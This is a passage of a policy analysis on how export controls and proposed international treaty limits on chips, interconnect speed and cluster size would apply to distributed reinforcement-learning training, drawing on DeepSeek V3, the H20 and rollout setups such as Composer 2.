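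- It wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, that computes on one batch while another batch's data are in transit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1 to 1, so without any overlap the chips would have spent half their time waiting.
- It assigned up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to moving data.

DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, half the size of BF16.

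The export limit explains only some of these choices. Standard H100 servers have the same 400 Gbit/s connection per chip to other servers, so a developer with H100s would have faced much the same traffic between servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes the 1-to-1 ratio to that traffic, which arose because DeepSeek had spread the experts over eight servers. The four-server limit reduced the load on the same network. Avoiding tensor parallelism is the choice most clearly due to the NVLink cut, though the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also credits careful use of memory with making it possible.

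### Why one success is weak evidence

V3 shows that a capable team can train a strong model even when the speed of its fastest links is cut by more than half. DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so the full effect of the slower links is unknown. The 20 processing units used for communication make up 15% of each chip, which is equivalent to losing about 310 of the 2,048 accelerators. That figure overstates the computing capacity lost to the cap, since full-speed H100s also need some capacity for communication. But it leaves out the engineers' time, which may have been the greater loss.

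V3's low training cost is also a poor guide to the effect of the link limits. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 takes about 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. Most of that saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design and would have been possible on any chip. The H800's links might have hindered a developer training a model like Llama more, because tensor parallelism is more useful for such models.

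The published record also has a selection bias, because DeepSeek became famous by succeeding and teams that struggled with H800s had less reason to publish. It is therefore weak evidence of how much the limit slowed Chinese developers as a group.

The number of chips may have mattered more than the speed of the links between them. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 accelerators, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the total to just over 2,000. The link limit was in force for only about 13 months, which was too short to see whether its effect would grow as models got larger.

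Adapting to slower links gets easier once one developer has done it. DeepSeek released its communication software, so other developers can use it without repeating the work. DualPipe originally required two copies of the model's weights because of its two-directional schedule, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* reports turned out to be unnecessary. A limit on link speed may therefore hinder later developers much less than the first.

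### The H20 and rollouts

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the 2023 tests. The revised rule had a lower tier, for which exporters had to notify the government before shipping to China. A chip fell into that tier if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just short of the first test's score threshold and the second test's density threshold.

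Once export controls no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the H800's speed. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it about a fifth faster.

This combination suits text generation, which often depends more on reading weights from memory than on arithmetic. At Hugging Face's estimated speed for the 32-billion-parameter model, an H100 uses only about 8% of its computing power. An H20 has roughly twice that amount, so it could plausibly generate rollouts at the same speed. Eight H20s have only as much computing power as 1.2 H100s, but their 768 gigabytes of memory can hold DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per weight, which eight H100s can't do.

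Fast links also speed up the generation of samples, which Zhao and colleagues call a critical bottleneck in RL. They calculate a theoretical limit of 67 tokens a second for one V3 answer when each expert is on its own chip and the chips communicate at 50 gigabytes a second. At 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, the speed of a GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. The H20's links are slower than the rack's and connect only eight chips, but they remove much of the communication delay within a server.

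The H20 has limits as a rollout chip. Software that processes more rollouts together would soon reach the H20's low arithmetic limit, while an H100's throughput would keep rising. The H20 is also at a disadvantage on agent tasks, because processing long prompts takes a lot of arithmetic. A trainer limited by arithmetic would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H100. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, describes the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's leading chips for training but suitable for inference.

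Chinese companies may have used Nvidia's H20 chips for training as well as inference. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that in April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for restricting the H20, partly because Tencent had installed some in a facility used to train a large model. But any such restriction risks helping Chinese chipmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might create an opportunity for them.

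### Link speed returns as a test

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to an Nvidia filing. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Link speed was again a criterion, this time alongside memory speed, and the filing mentioned no minimum computing power.

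These properties make a chip good at generating text, but the government told Nvidia it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The decision is therefore weak evidence that officials were worried about RL rollouts in particular. It led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

In July 2025, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the expectation of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, these chips must have a processing score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500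 gigabytes a second. Neither limit covers link speed. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't reduce supply to US customers. The H200 qualifies, with the computing power of an H100, more memory and full-speed links.

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the Bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. At almost the same time, the government tightened control over chips outside China. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), guidance in May had confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries still needed licences. But Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

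A new rule addresses this by covering overseas data centres that supply "significant computing power" to firms in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its start date is 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

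Renting matters for RL because rollouts can run on a different continent from the trainer, as Composer 2 demonstrated. A company could in principle keep its trainer at home and rent rollout capacity abroad. A rule based on who uses the computing power can cover that arrangement, but a test of link speed cannot.

### From single chips to linked clusters

An export threshold restricts what a manufacturer may sell. The 2022 rule used the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so officials could classify a chip without seeing it. A treaty limit would instead restrict how owners connect the chips they have. Inspectors would have to examine the network, and the owner could change it after they left.

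The treaty proposals are also far stricter than the export controls. A server with eight H800s could exchange 3,200 Gbit/s with other servers, 128 times the threshold in MIRI's draft. DeepSeek depended on those connections to spread V3's experts over eight servers. Its success is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could have trained V3 under MIRI's limit, which would restrict the network it used to adapt to the export controls.

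The lesson about loopholes applies better to cluster-size limits. A chip originally needed a licence only if it met tests for both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia reduced the link speed, which was easier to give up, and kept the processing power. The 2023 rule closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test, so slower links no longer exempted a powerful chip. MIRI's draft avoids the gap by counting chips together if they meet any one of its conditions, so slowing the links between chips in one building would not exempt them. The H20 also strengthens the case for MIRI's memory test, because about 107 H20s could count as sixteen H100-equivalents while having eight times the memory of sixteen H100s.

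US export controls also contain something closer to a cluster-size limit. Since 2022, they have restricted the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 metres square and three metres high. The Institute for Progress thought DeepSeek's V3 cluster had probably breached this limit, which would make V3 evidence of weak enforcement as well as clever engineering. One commenter warned the Bureau that a Chinese owner could quietly expand a system past the threshold after the exporter had checked it.

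This limit would not have covered distant rollout workers even if it had been perfectly enforced. The Bureau explained in its 2023 replies that computers connected over the internet across long distances are not a supercomputer. A large trainer in one room could still count as a supercomputer, but the machines in other cities generating its rollouts would not add to the total.

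## What policy analyses say each limit still reaches

Pretraining, the RL trainer and the rollout workers need different hardware, so a limit can stop one of them without affecting another. The table applies the evidence to each form of limit, using levels from rules and proposals where they exist.

| Limit | Pretraining | RL trainer | Rollouts at other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents in one building | Covers the largest runs | Covers only the very largest | Leaves them alone |
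| 16 H100-equivalents at one site | Stops large undeclared runs in one place | Stops full training of the largest models | Leaves small sites alone |
| 25 Gbit/s between sites | Stops ordinary methods but not low-communication ones | Slows a trainer split across sites | Leaves them alone |
| About 1 MB/s between servers | Stops the methods tested so far | Stops a trainer that needs several servers | Slows the largest models severely |
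| Eight chips per scale-up domain | Raises the cost | Would have allowed Composer 2's arrangement | Raises the price of long agent tasks |
| Any joint work on one job | Covers it | Covers it | Covers them, if inspectors can connect the sites |

### Linked computing power

The Biden order's threshold was about 100,000 H100s in one building, so some very large RL runs would fall below it even if all their chips were in one place. Reflection's 10,500 GB300s, for example, are equivalent to roughly 26,000 H100s.

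For larger runs, developers can use more compute without exceeding the limit by moving rollouts outside the main cluster. By Cursor's and Prime Intellect's figures, between a quarter and four-fifths of the work can be moved, so a developer could use between 133,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents for RL before the main cluster reached 100,000. On this evidence, RL weakens a limit of this kind by a factor of 1.3 to 5.

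The same factor applies to MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but it adds little hardware there. A trainer with 16 H100s can keep up with only 5 to 64 more H100s generating rollouts, and it lacks the memory to update every weight of a very large model. A low limit therefore still hinders RL on the largest models, even though it does not restrict the rollout sites.

The margin is thinner for medium-sized models, because Scher and colleagues set a lower ceiling for post-training. They would ban post-training runs above 10²³ operations, and they count all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the general ceiling of 10²⁴, but only 73 days to reach 10²³. If other machines do four-fifths of the operations by generating rollouts, the sixteen H100s could do the rest in about 15 days. These estimates assume an optimistic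 speed, but even at a fifth of that speed, the H100s would need less than three months for their share.

Better algorithms would reduce the margin further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A limit of sixteen H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods, including distributed ones, but methods that developers have already published would remain available.

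### Link speed

A threshold of 25 Gbit/s does almost nothing to slow rollouts. INTELLECT-2 delivered its weights at about 0.6 Gbit/s, and Composer 2 needed about the same on average with compressed updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a stricter cap that the US Bureau of Industry and Security once put out for comment, which would limit links leaving an authorised group of chips to 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s). Composer 2's updates of roughly 22 GB would take about 22 seconds to cross such a link, a small part of a five-minute training step.

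Ansari rates twenty governance mechanisms by readiness, classing limits built into chips as speculative and limits on external network equipment as feasible in the near term. He also cites other researchers' warning that the long-term value of network restrictions is "increasingly questionable" as distributed training improves. As of April 2026, he had found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate work.

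Three months later, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a much tighter limit on two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight model sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text generation sent about 10 kB/s. Using DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps cut the total training traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which were easy to tell apart from text generation. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

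They warn that the method may not be effective for RL and leave that question for later work. Traffic figures from actual RL runs give a partial answer. Sending Composer 2's updates every five minutes takes about 73 MB/s, so a limit of 1 MB/s would stretch each delivery to six hours. If a model with 32 billion weights compressed its updates a hundredfold, they would need only about 2 MB/s. The 1 MB/s limit would then roughly double the time between updates, which good asynchronous methods can tolerate.

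The limit would also make it harder to return the record of expert choices that helped keep Composer 2's training stable. The record takes up almost a kilobyte per token, so at 1 MB/s a whole server could return records for only about 1,000 tokens a second. A tight cap would therefore severely hinder the kind of RL that produced Composer 2, but it would hinder RL on smaller models much less.

Nobody could impose such a cap outside declared data centres, because its limit of 8 Mbit/s is slower than many household connections and ordinary people would break the rule by accident. A tight cap can stop the owner of a declared inference centre from using it for large-scale RL, but it cannot reach small undeclared sites.

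The limit would also burden lawful services. At 1 MB/s, a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would take more than eleven days to load. Image generation in the experiments peaked at about 700 kB/s with only one request every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy 72-chip system generating text sends about 1.4 MB/s, so regulators would have to adjust the limit to the size of the system and the service.

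An exception for loading models would help those services, but a weight update in RL is also a model load. One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed solutions could separate the two. The operator first puts the weights on a server that the inspectors trust, and the inspectors confirm that the model is allowed before it goes to the other machines. This would barely affect a chatbot company that changes its model every few weeks, but an RL run would need approval for every update, since each one creates a new model. The solution looks more useful against rollouts than a speed limit alone, although they did not test it.

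Their prototype also runs as ordinary software on the owner's machines, so the owner could alter it. They consider it a way to build confidence within one country, and say a treaty would need a more secure version.

### The size of the fastest groups

A cap on scale-up domains does not separate training from inference well, because both use fast links within a server or rack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises this objection to using traffic inside servers to tell the two apart. The report also casts doubt on classifying work by the number of chips in use. This method can reveal a large training run at a cloud company with many customers, but a state with its own data centres can divide the work into smaller jobs.

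Such a cap may even burden lawful services more than rollouts. Small domains raise costs most at high speeds, which waiting customers often expect, whereas all but the longest rollouts can run more slowly.

### Joint work

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the clause about joint work covers RL setups that the other tests would miss. Suppose a developer splits its trainer and rollout workers across ten sites with twelve H100s each, and nine of the sites receive updates at 0.6 Gbit/s each. No site has more than sixteen H100s, and the links total only 5.4 Gbit/s. But the 120 chips are "networked to perform workloads together", so they form one covered cluster under the draft and must all be in declared facilities.

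The legal question is easy, but detecting a violation is hard. An inspector who visits one of the sites finds twelve chips running a model and sending text, which is lawful on its own. To establish a violation, the inspector must show that the text trains a model elsewhere. More than forty such links would together exceed 25 Gbit/s, but that helps only if the inspector already knows which links to add up.

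The trainer is the best place to look. In *ECHO-2*, as in the other RL runs, every rollout goes to one central cluster, and closing that cluster would end the run. Closing a single rollout site would slow the run only slightly. *AuroraRL* describes assigning work to rollout machines on time-limited leases, so that if one stops responding, the system gives its share to another.

If the trainer is in a declared facility, inspectors have strong powers. Before any run above 10²² operations, the developer must hand over the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. These rules fit pretraining better than RL, because in RL the policy generates most of the training data during the run. To apply the joint-work clause, inspectors would have to keep checking where the rollouts came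 from. If the trainer is hidden, they have no declared run to start from.

### How visible a dispersed project would be

Policymakers often confuse distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, with decentralised training, in which a community supplies the hardware and no central body is in charge. Kryś and colleagues distinguish the two and expect both to make runs harder to detect. They also expect post-training to suit both especially well. Decentralised training could also be harder to stop, because a true peer-to-peer network has no operator whom a government can order to shut it down.

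The RL evidence supports the concern about detection more than the concern about shutdown. Composer 2 was a distributed run controlled by a single company. INTELLECT-2 used volunteers' machines, but Prime Intellect controlled the trainer and could have stopped the run at any time. RL without a central trainer would be a larger step than either run.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant and the largest companies to keep their lead, because low-communication methods change where developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need. They suggest that export controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. They leave open whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall, since it could also spread power more widely and let people contribute private data without handing it over.

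Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, interviewed in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, were less worried. They argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already record how much their customers use. The article adds that a secret project would still need large buildings and major fibre construction, which are easy to notice.

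RL weakens the part of this argument about construction. Cursor's rollout clusters received their updates through ordinary cloud storage and needed no dedicated fibre to the trainer. Transformer itself named RL as a possible exception for this reason, though Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that RL was not yet well understood. The part about ownership still holds, because Cursor rented its capacity from commercial suppliers, which would have known who was using many chips and could have told a government that asked.

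In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued more broadly against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches small companies. If the government raises it, developers can soon reach the old level of capability below the new threshold. He pointed out that models with 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release. A threshold for each data centre also misses a training run divided among several.

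Ball was unsure whether developers could divide training between data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Composer 2 and ECHO-2 have since shown that they can do this for rollouts. His objection is therefore strong against limits that count each building separately. It is weaker against a limit on the whole run's compute, which applies wherever the chips are, although someone still has to measure the total. Epoch AI takes a middle position, in which compute figures help regulators decide which models to examine and tests show what those models can do.

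### The memory amendment

MIRI amended its definition of a covered cluster in April 2026, after a literature review and simulations suggested that someone could train a large model across many small, unregistered sites. Chips now also count as a covered cluster if they have more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. The memory test makes each permitted site smaller. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model would therefore cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

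Those estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. They also concern sites that each compute gradients, which takes far more memory than generating text. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the effect on rollouts.

The amendment changes nothing for sites that use H100s, since sixteen of them reach the computing limit and the memory limit together. It tightens the limit on memory-rich chips such as the H20, whose allowed number at an undeclared site falls from about 107 to 13.

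The new test also prevents a single small undeclared site from holding the largest models. Even a 4.5-bit copy of Kimi K3 no longer fits, whatever chips the owner uses. A trillion-weight model at 8 bits still fits, but with less room for simultaneous rollouts. The amendment thus makes rollouts more expensive but leaves a wide range of useful models below the limit. Inspectors would have to keep reviewing the limit as developers find ways to store models in less memory.

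### Repairs that do not depend on the links

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. None of these depends on the chips being connected by a fast link, so they remain useful against dispersed RL.

| Repair | What it requires | Who bears most of the burden | Effect on dispersed RL |
|---|---|---|---|
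| Chip registry and production limits | Tracking chips from factory to data centre | Chipmakers, sellers and owners | Leaves fewer chips for hidden work |
| Ceiling on post-training compute | Adding up operations across all sites | Developers who adapt existing models | Covers RL wherever it runs |
| Checks on declared workloads | Detailed records and trusted machines to repeat samples | Data-centre operators and their customers | Can reveal RL in declared facilities |
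| Challenge inspections | Credible suspicion and political agreement | Governments and the inspected sites | Can confirm a suspicion |
| Whistleblower protection | Safe ways to report, and asylum where needed | Governments | Works best when many people are involved |

A registry tracks chips regardless of how they are connected. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would update their registries at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Monitoring would begin at the factory, which is practical because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But the registries would list only chips in covered clusters. Governments would need to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of smaller sets of chips, which could include those at rollout sites.

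Registering every AI chip would close this gap but would involve many small owners. Scher and colleagues decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have found the larger clusters. Ansari considers a registry feasible in the near term, along with software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal. Under the draft, the United States and China could also limit annual chip production. Such a limit would restrict both hidden RL and lawful inference, because they use the same chips.

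The ceiling on post-training is the only one of these repairs that deals with RL directly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps it at 10²³ operations, a tenth of the ceiling for other training. A lower figure makes sense because a little RL can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI cites scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o got 48% and o1 got 77%, though o1 also ran for longer on each answer.

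The ceiling would have ruled out some well-known runs, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose RL used roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. That is six times the limit and about a fifth of the computing used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The draft's definitions include RL but do not specify whether discarded rollouts count towards the total, which affects how much RL the limit permits. For a run like INTELLECT-2, counting only the trainer's operations would permit about five times as much RL as counting everything.

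MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute on capability is uncertain and that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of sixteen H100s. A compute ceiling therefore makes large-scale RL illegal but does not help inspectors detect it. It also does not restrict the extra inference that, as Ord points out, can improve a finished model.

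Checks on declared workloads can make some of that work visible. An operator records what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of those computations on machines they trust. This can confirm that a particular model produced a particular text, but it can't show what anyone later did with the text. For RL, inspectors would also need to check whether the model's weights kept changing. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against owners who try to mislead them.

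These checks could expose customers' conversations and companies' trade secrets. As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. If RL made training too hard to distinguish from inference, lawful services would be harmed.

Inspectors can investigate individual suspicions but cannot search for hundreds of small sites. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and explored a three-layer inspection system for AI, which would give inspectors more than one way to find a violation.

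Whistleblowers can provide the suspicion that an inspection needs. The draft would protect employees, contractors and suppliers, cancel secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. If each of n sites has an independent chance q of someone reporting it, the chance that the whole project stays secret is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1%, a project with 1,000 sites has a 37% chance of staying secret, and one with 5,000 sites has less than a 1% chance. This is the best argument for the memory amendment, which forces a hidden project to use more sites. The amendment protects less against RL that starts from a downloaded model, because it needs less computing than frontier pretraining and therefore fewer sites. A project with 100 sites has a 90% chance of staying secret.
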